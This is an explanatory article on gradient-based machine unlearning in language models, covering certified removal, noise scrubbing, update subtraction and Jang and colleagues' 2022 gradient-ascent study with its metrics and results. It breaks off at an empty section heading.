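# Gradient-Based Unlearning in Language Models, 2020 to 2024: How It Developed and What It Left Unsolved

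## What does it mean for a language model to unlearn something?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove something a model learned in training, such as one person's data, a copyrighted novel or instructions for making a toxin. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, most methods that change the model itself are gradient-based. They train the finished model a little further on an objective chosen to make it forget. Between about 2020 and 2024, researchers developed this idea into a field with its own methods and benchmarks. What these methods can do depends on how the information got into the model.

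### How training puts text into a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that are set randomly before training. A large model has billions of them. During training, the developer feeds the model real text and compares its prediction at each position with the token that followed.

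The measure of error is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Over a passage *y* that follows a prompt *x*, the losses of the single tokens add up:

loss(*y* | *x*; θ) = −log p(*y*₁ | *x*; θ) − log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁; θ) − …

Here θ stands for all the weights. A very low loss on a passage means that the model gives that exact wording a high probability, and it may reproduce the passage verbatim when given the right opening words.

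Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, calculus supplies a slope: how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The collection of all these slopes is the gradient, and the training program moves every weight a small step against it:

θ ← θ − η × gradient of the loss

The learning rate, η, keeps the step small. Training repeats the step on each new batch of text until the text runs out. Gradient-based unlearning updates the model in the same way but with a different loss. Gradient ascent, its simplest form, reverses the sign, so the loss on the unwanted text goes up.

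Each of these steps slightly changes many weights that the model also uses for other text, rather than storing a sentence in one place. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) studied this process in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, by inserting chosen facts into the training text and recording the probability of the right answer at every step. Each encounter with a fact raised the probability, which then fell part of the way back until the fact appeared again. The model's knowledge of a fact is therefore what remains of many small gains. *LMEnt* (2025) found that the number of times a fact appears does not by itself determine whether a model learns it or later forgets it, so a developer cannot tell from the training text how well the model has learned a fact.

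Deleting a row from a database deletes the fact stored in it. But if a company deletes a web page from a language model's training data a month after training ended, the model's weights do not change. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) starts its argument from this contrast, because so much of the public discussion assumes that a model works like a database.

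### Why people wanted deletion

Privacy was the first motive for unlearning. Language models memorise some of their training text, including personal details, and users can sometimes extract it. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. A search engine can comply by removing a link from its index. Machine-learning researchers have commonly read Article 17 as covering trained models too, though Cooper and colleagues note that this is still debated. If it does cover them, destroying a whole model because one person objected would be extreme, so researchers looked for a narrower remedy.

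The second motive was copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, as Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) recount in *SoK*, a survey of the field. Other rights holders have similar reasons to want their work removed. The third motive came from AI safety. A model that has learned enough biology, chemistry or computer security might help someone without expert training to do serious damage, so the developer or a government wants that capability removed, even if nobody has filed a request.

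The standard for success depends on which of these motives applies. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) sorts them into access revocation, where an owner wants data back, and model correction, where the developer wants to fix a fault. Revocation may require proof that the data is gone. For correction, a method with no formal guarantee can still be useful, as other imperfect safety measures are. Much of the confusion about whether unlearning "works" comes from judging a method built for one purpose by the needs of the other.

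### The retrained model as the standard

The technical definition starts from a division of the training data. The forget set is the text, facts or examples whose influence the model should lose. The retain set is, in the formal definition, everything else. If *D* is the full training data, *F* the forget set and *A* the training procedure, then

retain set *R* = *D* without *F*
retrained model = *A*(*R*)

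The usual standard for perfect unlearning is the retrained model, the one the developer would have got by training from scratch without the forget set. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still defines exact unlearning this way. In experiments, the term "retain set" often covers much less than all the training data outside the forget set. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that in TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, the retain set contains only text that resembles the forget set, and separate tests cover general knowledge.

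Exact unlearning produces a model that is statistically the same as the retrained one, meaning that it could just as well have come out of a retraining run. The weights need not match, because training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, and two runs on identical data give different weights. Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and tries to get close to the retrained model's behaviour without the retraining. All the gradient-based methods for language models in later sections are approximate.

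Retraining a large model to remove data is very expensive, and it discards all the earlier training. Thousands of people might also request deletion at different times. Liu suggests that companies could collect requests and satisfy them in a batch whenever they retrain anyway, perhaps once a year. This seems reasonable for requests that can wait, but the law requires erasure without undue delay.

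Exact unlearning takes less compute if the developer prepares for it before training. The developer splits the data into *N* separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose part held the data, which takes roughly 1/*N* of the compute needed to retrain on all the data. This method cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. It also suits large language models poorly, because they owe much of their ability to training one network on everything.

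Even with unlimited computing power, retraining a model without certain data would require someone to find that data. Picking every reference to Harry Potter out of a trillion tokens is a large project, and outside auditors usually cannot see the training data at all. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) conclude that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models. They settle for the looser goal that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should keep everything else. That goal is easier to test, but it doesn't specify how the model should answer questions about what it has forgotten. A retrained model might respond to a question about a missing fact with a refusal, a vague guess or a confident mistake, and nobody knows which without running the experiment.

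### One address, three aims

Suppose that Ilse Varnholt, an invented person, lives at 14 Tanner's Row. Her address appears in three documents in a model's training data: a newspaper profile, the minutes of a planning meeting and a chess club's membership list. When a user types "Ilse Varnholt lives at", the model supplies the address. At least three different outcomes could count as unlearning it.

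Unlearning can mean *erasing the influence of particular documents*. Suppose the request names the newspaper profile, and the developer retrains from scratch without it. This is perfect unlearning by the retrained-model standard, with a forget set of one article. It would satisfy the newspaper if the newspaper had asked to withdraw its own work, but it would not satisfy Varnholt. The minutes and the membership list are still in the training data, so the new model may well complete the sentence as before.

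*Erasing a fact wherever the model learned it.* Now the target is the link between her name and the address, whatever the source. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a project that aimed to stop a model producing Harry Potter content, whether it came from the books, blogs or news articles. A fact is not itself a piece of training data, so developers usually collect or generate texts about the person or topic and use those as the forget set.

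Deciding what belongs in that set takes judgment. For example, a neighbour's blog post might mention living next door to Varnholt, at number 12. If the developer leaves the post in the training data, the address may be recoverable. If the developer removes every page about Tanner's Row, the model also loses information about the neighbours and the history of the street. Cooper and colleagues regard this as a problem for the retrained-model standard, because someone must decide what to remove before there is a retrained model to compare with. Separately, a method could break the link between name and address but leave the rest of the newspaper profile in the model, where anyone with its first line might be able to extract it.

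*Preventing an output.* The developer could instead put a filter behind the model that blocks any reply containing the address. This solves the problem for ordinary users, but the model is unchanged, and the filter must hold a copy of the address to recognise it. Instructing the model to act as if it did not know the address raises the same problem. Liu observes that for an obscure person, the developer would have to write the private detail into the prompt, from which it might leak.

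Thoroughly erasing information from a model does not guarantee that the model will never output it. A user who pastes the planning minutes into the conversation can get the address from a model that was never trained on it. The model may also infer an answer from the information that remains. Cooper and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records that still reveals something about her health, because it learned from the records of similar people and the user's prompt supplies her age group and neighbourhood.

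A language model can complete a passage word for word even when its training data contained no exact copy. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch and looked for 50-token training passages that a model could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Some passages had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, some remained there as shorter fragments, and some were patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When the researchers also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated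 the experiment on OLMo-2-1B with 1,000 memorised passages, and a significant share again remained extractable.

The 40% comes from passages that the first model could already complete, many of which were easy to predict, so it should not be treated as a rate for private facts. A model cannot predict a house number from general knowledge of the language. In Varnholt's case, unlearning is more likely to fail because the developer missed a fourth document, and the drop from 40% to 1% suggests that a wider search helps.

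### Removal and suppression

Removal means taking the information out of the weights, while suppression means leaving it there but stopping the model from expressing it. Some researchers use "removal" more narrowly, for taking examples out of the data before training. Retraining without any document that gives Varnholt's address achieves removal, and the output filter is suppression. Which one is needed depends on the reason for unlearning. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while suppression may be enough for keeping harmful knowledge out of a chatbot's replies.

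It is not obvious whether gradient-based unlearning removes information from a model or only suppresses it, as a filter clearly does. These methods change the weights, as removal must, but developers usually judge the change by its effect on the model's outputs. A model that has lost the address and a model that still holds it but no longer produces it can give the same answer to "Where does Ilse Varnholt live?" Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent among the methods intended for removal, but in the same survey they report growing doubt that it removes anything.

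## Where did the idea of unlearning by gradient come from?

Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), their method recast the training data as a set of sums, so that deleting an example meant correcting only the sums that included it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA, the split-data scheme described in the previous section. Cao and Yang's method suits few kinds of model, and SISA requires preparation before training. Researchers turned to gradients hoping to correct a single trained model with a fraction of the computation.

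### Removing one number from a mean

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and its training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Its loss on a number *x* is half the squared error, ½(θ − *x*)². The total loss over the five numbers is lowest when θ equals their mean, so training ends at 6. Someone then asks the developer to delete the 10. Retraining on the remaining four numbers would set θ to their mean, which is 5.

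The slope of the loss on *x* is θ − *x*. For the number 10, at θ = 6, the slope is −4, and one step of gradient ascent with size ¼ gives

6 + ¼ × (6 − 10) = 5

This is exactly the retrained model, and the developer only needed to know the deleted number and how many others remained.

The step works because 6 was the minimum. The slopes for all five numbers add up to zero there, so the slopes for the four remaining numbers add up to +4, the opposite of the slope for 10. Moving up the loss on 10 is therefore the same as moving down the total loss on the other four. The right step size depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as θ moves. Each remaining number contributes a curvature of 1, for a total of 4. Dividing the slope of 4 by this curvature gives a distance of one unit to the new minimum.

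After that step, the two directions no longer match. At θ = 5 the slopes for the remaining numbers cancel, so descent on them would stop, but the slope for 10 is now −5, steeper than before. A second ascent step moves the weight to 3.75 and a third to about 2.19. Each step increases the distance from 10 by a quarter, and the fifth takes the weight below zero, although the data contained no negative numbers. Squared error has no upper limit, so ascent never stops by itself. A language model's loss has no upper limit either, and the resulting instability became a major concern of later research.

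### A Newton step with a certificate

Dividing a slope by a curvature to find a minimum is Newton's method. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, used it to delete examples from linear models, which make predictions from a weighted sum of an example's features. With many weights, the curvature becomes a table called the Hessian, *H*, which records how the slope for each weight changes as every other weight moves. Their update is

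new weights = old weights + *H*⁻¹ × (gradient of the deleted example's share of the loss)

where *H* covers only the remaining data. For squared error, the curvature is the same everywhere and the step lands exactly on the retrained model, as it did with the mean. For logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes-or-no predictions, the curvature varies, so the step lands close to the retrained model but usually misses it slightly.

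Approximate removal can still reveal what was deleted. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each weight responds to only one training example and stays at zero if that example is absent. If the removal leaves such a weight small but not zero, anyone who inspects it can tell that the example was in the training data.

They hide this leftover error with noise. Before training, the developer adds a random term to the loss, which shifts the final weights unpredictably. The shift has to be large enough to mask whatever the Newton step leaves behind. Their standard, ε-certified removal, requires that for every set *T* of possible models

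e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model is in *T*) / P(retrained model is in *T*) ≤ e^ε

At ε = 0, the two are statistically identical. At ε = 1, no outcome is more than about 2.7 times as likely for one as for the other. A looser version, used in the experiments, also allows a small probability δ that this limit fails.

Removal was much faster than retraining in one test, where a pre-trained language model called RoBERTa turned movie reviews into features and a linear model used them to classify each review as positive or negative. Deleting data from the linear model took 0.07 seconds, while retraining it took 61.5 seconds. The noise reduced accuracy somewhat. On photographs of scenes, a model that could handle more than 10,000 removals scored 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary one. The errors from successive removals also add up, and the developer has to retrain when their total exceeds what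 the noise can mask.

RoBERTa did not change in this experiment. The certificate covers the linear layer. It extends to the whole system only if the underlying network was trained on data that nobody will ask to delete, or was trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result.

The proof depends on a convex loss, one that curves upward like a bowl. Guo and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, which gives the loss a single lowest point, and deleting one example from a large dataset moves that point only slightly. Deep networks, which pass data through many layers, have losses with many low points, and retraining without one example could end at a different one. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses as unsupported. The size of the Hessian is another obstacle, since it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights.

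### Descent on the remaining data

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) avoided the Hessian. After each deletion, its algorithm starts from the old weights, takes a few gradient descent steps on the remaining data, and adds random noise before the developer publishes the model. It never performs gradient ascent on the deleted example. In the mean example, descent with a step of ½ on the average loss of the four remaining numbers moves the weight from 6 to 5.5, then 5.25, then 5.125, and extra steps only bring it closer to 5.

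The proof needs a strongly convex loss, whose curvature never falls below some positive number *m*. Deleting one of *n* examples then moves the minimum by at most 2*L*/(*mn*), where *L* is the steepest slope that the loss on one example can have. If the curvature also never exceeds *M*, each descent step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by at most

(*M* − *m*) / (*M* + *m*)

With *m* = 1 and *M* = 3, this factor is ½, so ten steps shrink the distance about a thousandfold, and the noise only has to mask the remaining distance.

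Under these conditions the developer can process any number of deletions without the error building up, which was an advance on Guo and colleagues' method. The noise also protects against an attacker who compares the models published before and after a deletion to work out which example was removed. If a loss is convex but has no minimum curvature, Neel and colleagues add a penalty on large weights to provide one, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

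In a deep network, the curvature can be zero or negative in places, so the limits on how far the minimum moves and how quickly descent approaches it both fail. The method would also take a lot of compute for a language model, because every descent step uses the gradient over all the remaining data. Developers often train large models on most of their text only once, so a single step could take about as much compute as the original training.

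### Scrubbing with noise

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried to make deep image classifiers forget part of their training data, called the forget set. They pointed out that a classifier that no longer answers "9" may still hold information about nines in its weights. Their standard was that an attacker who can inspect the weights should learn no more about the forget set than they could from a model retrained without it. They measured the gap by comparing the range of weights that could result from training and then scrubbing with the range that could result from retraining.

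For a quadratic loss, whose curvature is constant, they derived an update that reproduces the retrained model exactly. Once training has converged, it reduces to the same Newton step. For deep networks they replaced the Hessian with a cheaper estimate, based on the Fisher information, of how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions on the retain set. This estimate proved too crude for a Newton step, so they left the step out and kept only the noise:

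new weight = old weight + noise, with noise size proportional to (Fisher value)^(−¼)

A weight with a Fisher value 16 times higher than another's gets half as much noise. The noise therefore does the most damage to weights that matter little for performance on the retain set, including those used mainly for the forget set.

Golatkar and colleagues also computed an upper bound on the information left in the weights. In a deep network this bound depends on approximations, and its values were too high to show that the information was gone. The bound was about 3,300 nats (one nat is roughly 1.4 bits) for 100 images of one face, and about 458,000 nats for a whole class in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

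One of their comparison methods, which they called "Negative Gradient", was gradient ascent on the forget set. They used it to remove one celebrity from a classifier of ten celebrities' faces. Judged by error rates, ascent looked almost perfect. The model misclassified every training image of that celebrity and none of the other nine, and its error rate on new images was 18.4%, the same as the retrained model's. The noise method raised the error rate on the other nine to 3.3%.

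The ranking changed when Golatkar and colleagues ran a relearning test, in which they trained the models on the forgotten images again and timed the recovery. Models recovered quickly after ascent but took longer after noise scrubbing, closer to the time needed by a model that had never been trained on the images. They concluded that ascent had removed very little information. This was early evidence, though from small image classifiers, that a model can have a high error rate on the forget set and still retain what it learned from it.

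Gradient ascent showed another weakness when the task was to forget 100 images of a person rather than the whole person. The retrained model misclassified only 15.3% of those images, because it could still recognise the face from other photographs. The target was therefore an error rate of 15.3%, but ascent left it at zero. A developer who doesn't know the retrained model's error rate has no obvious way to tell when ascent has gone far enough.

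### Subtracting the training updates

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, took the idea of reversing training more literally. During training, the developer logs which examples went into each batch and how much that batch changed every weight. When a deletion request arrives, the developer subtracts the changes from every batch that contained the example:

new weights = final weights − sum of the changes from the affected batches

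Graves and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell that chosen pictures had been in the training data. The attack recognised 97% of them before the subtraction and none afterwards. But continuing to train on other data also brought the figure to zero within three passes. In a separate test on handwritten digits, an attacker could still reconstruct somewhat recognisable images of the removed digit after ten passes of such training. Success against one attack is therefore weak evidence of removal, and Graves and colleagues caution that such attacks do not measure how much information a model has kept.

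Subtraction also differs from retraining, as they acknowledge, because each batch's change to the weights depends on where the earlier batches left them. For example, a single weight might start at 0, with each training step moving it halfway to a target, first 10 and then 2. The first step adds 5, and the second subtracts 1.5, leaving the weight at 3.5. Deleting the 10 means subtracting 5, which leaves −1.5, whereas training on 2 alone would have moved the weight from 0 to 1. Subtraction can therefore be inexact even when the loss is convex, as it is here.

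The method works best for small deletions. Undoing up to about 1% of the batches had little effect on accuracy. Beyond that, accuracy fell quickly, although a little more training restored it. Storing the log is a bigger problem for large models. At two bytes per weight, recording the update from one batch takes 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights, and a run of 100,000 batches would need 1.4 petabytes.

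Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, described this subtraction as a form of gradient ascent and studied how far the weights such methods produce are from those of the retrained model. They called the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights the verification error, which is 2.5 in the example with 10 and 2. They then wrote the training run as one formula and approximated each step in terms of the initial weights. To a first approximation, an example's contribution is its gradient at those initial weights, multiplied by the learning rate and by the number of times training used the example. A single ascent step can cancel that contribution without a log of updates.

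The approximation's error comes from what it omits. To reduce this error, Thudi and colleagues added a penalty during training that keeps the weights from moving far. On classifiers for small images and movie reviews, the penalty lowered the verification error with little loss of performance. Like the noise of Guo and colleagues and the log of Graves and colleagues, it requires the developer to prepare before training.

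Researchers disagree about whether unlearning should aim for weights close to those of a retrained model. Thudi and colleagues argue that it should, because a small verification error also limits many other measures of difference. But in the example from Guo and colleagues, a weight that should be zero is only small, and it still reveals the deleted data. Measuring verification error also requires the retrained model, which unlearning was supposed to make unnecessary. Thudi and colleagues offer an estimate that needs less computation and correlated with verification error in their tests. Thudi later argued, with others, for defining unlearning by an auditable procedure rather than by the final weights.

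The reasoning behind these methods applies less well to large language models. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that gradient ascent starts a new path from where the original training ended, rather than reversing that training. They also note that methods that estimate each example's influence, such as the Newton step, assume the model responds almost linearly to small changes, which is not strictly true of deep networks.

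### Making chosen words less likely

A precursor for language models came from research on dull, repetitive writing. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that when a language model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct token but does not single out particular wrong ones. They added a loss for an unwanted token *c*:

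unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − *p*(*c*))

If the model gives *c* a probability of 0.9, this loss is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 0.01, and it is never negative.

A language model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. The unlikelihood loss pushes down the score of *c* with strength *p*(*c*), while gradient ascent on the ordinary loss pushes it down with strength 1 − *p*(*c*).

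| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from gradient ascent | Push from unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent pushes a token's probability down hardest when the token is already unlikely, much as the steps away from 10 kept growing in the mean example. The push from the unlikelihood loss, by contrast, fades as the token becomes unlikely.

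Welleck and colleagues combined this loss with the ordinary loss on the correct next token, so that the model kept learning normal text while it learned to avoid repeats. In another version, they let a trained model write continuations and penalised the repeated sequences it produced. Fewer than 1,500 updates reduced repetition substantially. If Ilse Varnholt's address were the unwanted text, the same loss would make "14 Tanner's Row" a less likely completion. But Welleck and colleagues penalised words that the model was still supposed to know and use elsewhere, and they did not test whether the loss could make it forget anything.

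## How did gradient ascent on text work, and what did the first study find?

Three years after unlikelihood training was introduced, Jang, Yoon and colleagues used gradients to make language models forget chosen passages, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Their paper, *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), was motivated by privacy. A South Korean chatbot called Iruda had disclosed real people's home addresses and bank account numbers, which led in 2021 to the first case against an AI system under the country's data protection law. Cleaning the training data or training with differential privacy would have required a new training run for every deletion request, so Jang and colleagues wanted a method that a developer could apply to a finished model in a few updates.

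### Reversing the training loss

Jang and colleagues used plain gradient ascent. They took the ordinary training loss, added up over all the tokens of a passage, and trained the model to make it larger on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η × gradient of the loss on the forget set

The update consists only of gradient ascent on the text to be forgotten. Later methods usually add a retain term to the loss to penalise changes in behaviour on the retain set. Without this term, only the small number of updates protected the rest of the model.

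The December 2022 version of the paper describes the method as gradient descent in the opposite direction, but the formula it prints is the unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues. The published version, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), prints the ordinary loss, to be maximised. Both versions report the same results for the same runs, so the correction presumably applied only to the formula. The difference matters when comparing methods because the two losses behave very differently once the text has become unlikely.

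Each update used the whole forget set as one batch, because smaller batches did more harm to the model's general abilities. Forgetting 32 passages took between 10 and 20 updates. In tests on a model with 1.3 billion weights, Jang and colleagues tried five learning rates spanning a factor of ten. Higher rates made the model forget faster but damaged it substantially, while lower rates preserved its abilities but did not complete the forgetting within ten updates. They chose 0.00005, in the middle of the range.

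### Measuring whether a passage is forgotten

Golatkar and colleagues had shown that a developer using gradient ascent has no obvious way to tell when to stop. Jang and colleagues proposed a rule based on two measures. The simpler one, memorisation accuracy, came from earlier research on how models memorise text:

memorisation accuracy = tokens predicted correctly / tokens to predict

At each position, the model sees the true passage up to that point, and only its top-ranked guess counts.

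Their own measure, extraction likelihood, tests whether the model can continue the passage without such help. The tester cuts the passage after the first token, gives the model the part before the cut, and lets it write a continuation, always taking the most probable token. The score for that cut is the share of *n*-token sequences in the continuation that also occur in the true remainder:

overlap = matching *n*-token sequences / all *n*-token sequences in the continuation

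The tester then repeats this through the rest of the passage, moving the cut one token later each time. Extraction likelihood is the average over all the cuts. Jang and colleagues set *n* to 10, so a match means ten consecutive tokens.

For example, suppose *n* = 2 and each word counts as one token. If the true remainder is "lives at 14 Tanner's Row" and the model writes "lives at 12 Mill Row", only one of the model's four word pairs, "lives at", occurs in the original, so the overlap is 25%. A perfect copy would score 100%.

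Extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy can differ widely. When the model generates a continuation, a single early mistake can make the rest diverge from the true text, whereas memorisation accuracy tests each prediction using the true preceding text, regardless of earlier errors. At one intermediate point in the experiments, the largest model had an extraction likelihood of 13% but still predicted 66% of the tokens correctly.

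Both measures start from the passage's own words, so a low score does not show how the model responds to other prompts. A question such as "Where does Ilse Varnholt live?" uses none of the newspaper's wording, and Jang and colleagues did not test questions or paraphrases. They also did not generate many random continuations to check whether any contained the passage. They acknowledge that varying the length of the opening is a naive way to vary the strength of an attack. They ran no relearning test, although Golatkar and colleagues had used one to show a weakness of gradient ascent on images.

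### The stopping rule

Under the rule, a passage counts as forgotten when both measures are no higher than their average on text the model has never seen. Jang and colleagues calculated these averages from 10,000 passages in a held-out part of the data. For the largest model, the limits were 5.53% for extraction likelihood and 34.02% for memorisation accuracy. The second figure means that the model could predict about a third of the tokens in text that was new to it.

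This average stands in for the retrained model, which Jang and colleagues did not train. It is a loose substitute because some passages are much more predictable than others. One passage they print is a standard software licence that appears in a vast number of code files, so a model retrained without one copy would almost certainly still reproduce it. Yet ten updates on groups of licence passages cut extraction likelihood from 75.8% to zero, probably far below what retraining without those copies would give. A passage with an unusual name and a random number, by contrast, might need a limit well below the average.

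The rule also has no lower limit. In one run, the largest model ended with a memorisation accuracy of 3% on the single passage it was meant to forget. A model that had never seen the passage would probably do much better by guessing common words. An attacker could infer from an unnaturally low score that someone had asked for the passage's deletion, much as an attacker could from the small leftover weight in Guo and colleagues' linear model.

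When Jang and colleagues trained a model to forget a group of passages, they applied the limits to the group's average. In a group of 32, one passage that the model still recites perfectly adds only 3.1 percentage points to the average extraction likelihood, so the group could pass even though the model had not forgotten that passage. They do not report whether this happened, but if it did, the model could still reveal a person's address contained in that passage.

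Unlearning some people's data may also put other people's privacy at risk. Jang and colleagues cite research on image models in which removing some examples exposed others, but they leave open whether the same happens in language models. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) cites later work by Chen and colleagues, who found that unlearning can make it easier to tell whether other examples were in the training data.

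### The main experiment

Jang and colleagues used GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. These open models were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of web pages, books, code, court opinions and other text. The forget sets came from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, a public collection of 15,000 Pile passages, each 200 tokens long, that models reproduce fairly easily. The examples printed in the paper are largely boilerplate, such as licences, lists of email addresses and publishers' contact details, and most of it is not private. In the main experiment, the researchers trained each model to forget 32 passages at once, and they repeated the run with five random selections.

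To measure collateral damage, they tested the models on nine tasks scored by accuracy, covering language, common sense, science and mathematics. One of these, Lambada, asks for the last word of a passage. The others are multiple-choice. The published version gives equal prominence to four dialogue tasks, scored by F1, a measure of how well the words of the model's reply match those of a human one. These are the averages before and after unlearning:

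| Model | Extraction likelihood (%) | Memorisation accuracy (%) | Nine tasks (accuracy) | Dialogue (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, before | 30.9 | 77.4 | 43.4 | 9.4 |
| 125M, after | 1.0 | 27.4 | 39.9 | 2.6 |
| 1.3B, before | 67.6 | 92.2 | 49.8 | 11.5 |
| 1.3B, after | 1.9 | 30.4 | 49.7 | 8.5 |
| 2.7B, before | 70.4 | 93.4 | 52.3 | 11.5 |
| 2.7B, after | 1.6 | 31.0 | 51.9 | 11.1 |

By these measures, the forgetting worked at every model size. The largest model lost 0.4 points on both task averages. The middle-sized model kept its accuracy but lost about a quarter of its dialogue score, and the smallest lost nearly three quarters of its dialogue score.

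In examples of the models' output after unlearning, they no longer reproduced the forgotten passages, but their continuations were unlike what a competent model would write from an unfamiliar page. Before unlearning, the 1.3B model could complete a page of publishers' addresses word for word from its first 100 tokens. Afterwards it reproduced about 3% of the rest, then drifted into phrases about "level one" and "level two". Given the opening of an artist's blog, it repeated the same sentence about an art project over and over.

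The larger models also needed fewer updates to forget: about 17 at 125M, 14 at 1.3B and 11 at 2.7B. Jang and colleagues concluded that larger models are "strong unlearners". Three sizes are limited evidence for this, and all three models used the same learning rate, which may not suit them equally.

### Comparison with two other remedies

Removing duplicates from training data makes a model less likely to memorise it. The models from the main study of this effect were not public, so Jang and colleagues used OPT, another open model family trained on data with duplicates removed. At 2.7B parameters, OPT's extraction likelihood on the target passages was 25.6%, well below GPT-Neo's original 70.4% but far above the 1.6% after unlearning. OPT scored slightly higher on both sets of tasks. The comparison is rough because OPT's training data included only part of the Pile and added other sources,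 which may explain some of the difference.

Reaching OPT's level of protection did much less harm than reaching the full stopping rule. The 2.7B model needed about five updates to get below OPT on both measures. Its task accuracy did not change, and its dialogue score rose from 11.5 to 12.5. Most of the damage to the smallest model, at 125M, came from the later updates. Its dialogue score fell to 8.0 when it reached OPT's level and to 2.6 when it met the full rule.

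The other remedy, differentially private decoding, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It mixes the model's predicted probabilities with an equal probability for every token, so that memorised words stand out less, and then picks the next token at random from the mixture. This cut extraction likelihood to zero but lowered the dialogue score of all three models to about 7. Unlearning did clearly better on the 2.7B model, with a score of 11.1, but much worse on the smallest model. Unlearning also targets the chosen passages, whereas the altered decoding affects everything the model writes.

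### All at once or in groups

When Jang and colleagues increased the forget set to 128 passages, the damage became serious at every model size. The 2.7B model's average accuracy over five runs fell from 52.3 to about 44, and individual runs ranged from 34.8 to 50.2. Random guessing on these tasks would average roughly 31, so the worst run lost most of its advantage over guessing. That model got 0.4% of the Lambada questions right, compared with 62.2% before.

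They then divided the same 128 passages into four groups of 32 and had the model forget one group at a time, moving on when each group met the stopping rule. This barely reduced average accuracy. The first groups stayed forgotten while the model was trained to forget the others, and the later groups took only one or two updates each.

The number of updates does not explain the difference. The 2.7B model needed about nine updates to forget 128 passages at once, slightly fewer than it needed for 32. Jang and colleagues suggest that the model forgot the later groups quickly because the passages resemble one another, so forgetting some lowers the probability of the rest. If so, the advantage might shrink with passages that have little in common, but they did not test this. The comparison also leaves out the dialogue tasks, which had revealed damage that did not show up in average accuracy.

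Unlearning passages in groups would suit a company that receives deletion requests over time, and Jang and colleagues concluded that developers could apply the method continually. However, they tested only four groups, which is a short trial for that purpose. Even 32 passages were too many for the smallest model, and sometimes four were too many. Unlearning one selection of four passages reduced its average accuracy from 43.4 to 36.2.

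### Which text does the most damage

The kind of text also mattered. Jang and colleagues took groups of eight passages from each of eight parts of the Pile and applied ten updates to the 1.3B model, which started with an average accuracy of 49.8.

| Source of the forgotten passages | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Enron emails | −0.4 |
| Software licences | −1.0 |
| Computer code | −1.1 |
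| Court opinions | −1.1 |
| Books | −1.9 |
| Web pages | −2.0 |
| Biomedical articles | −2.8 |
| Patent backgrounds | −4.5 |

Jang and colleagues observed that forgetting structured text, such as code or a list of email addresses, harmed the model less than forgetting ordinary English prose. If this pattern holds, a developer could remove Varnholt's entry in the chess club's membership list more safely than they could remove the newspaper profile. That would be unfortunate, because much private information appears in ordinary prose.

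The ranking is less firm than the averages suggest, partly because one group of patent passages brought accuracy down to 38.8, while the other four ended between 44.6 and 48.4. Without that group, the average loss for patents would be 2.9 points, about the same as for biomedical articles. Giving every source the same number of updates also complicates the comparison. Court opinions still had an extraction likelihood of 12.1% after ten updates, above the limit, so forgetting them properly would have taken more updates and might have done more damage. Most other sources were at zero and may have needed fewer than ten.

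### How far "little to no degradation" holds

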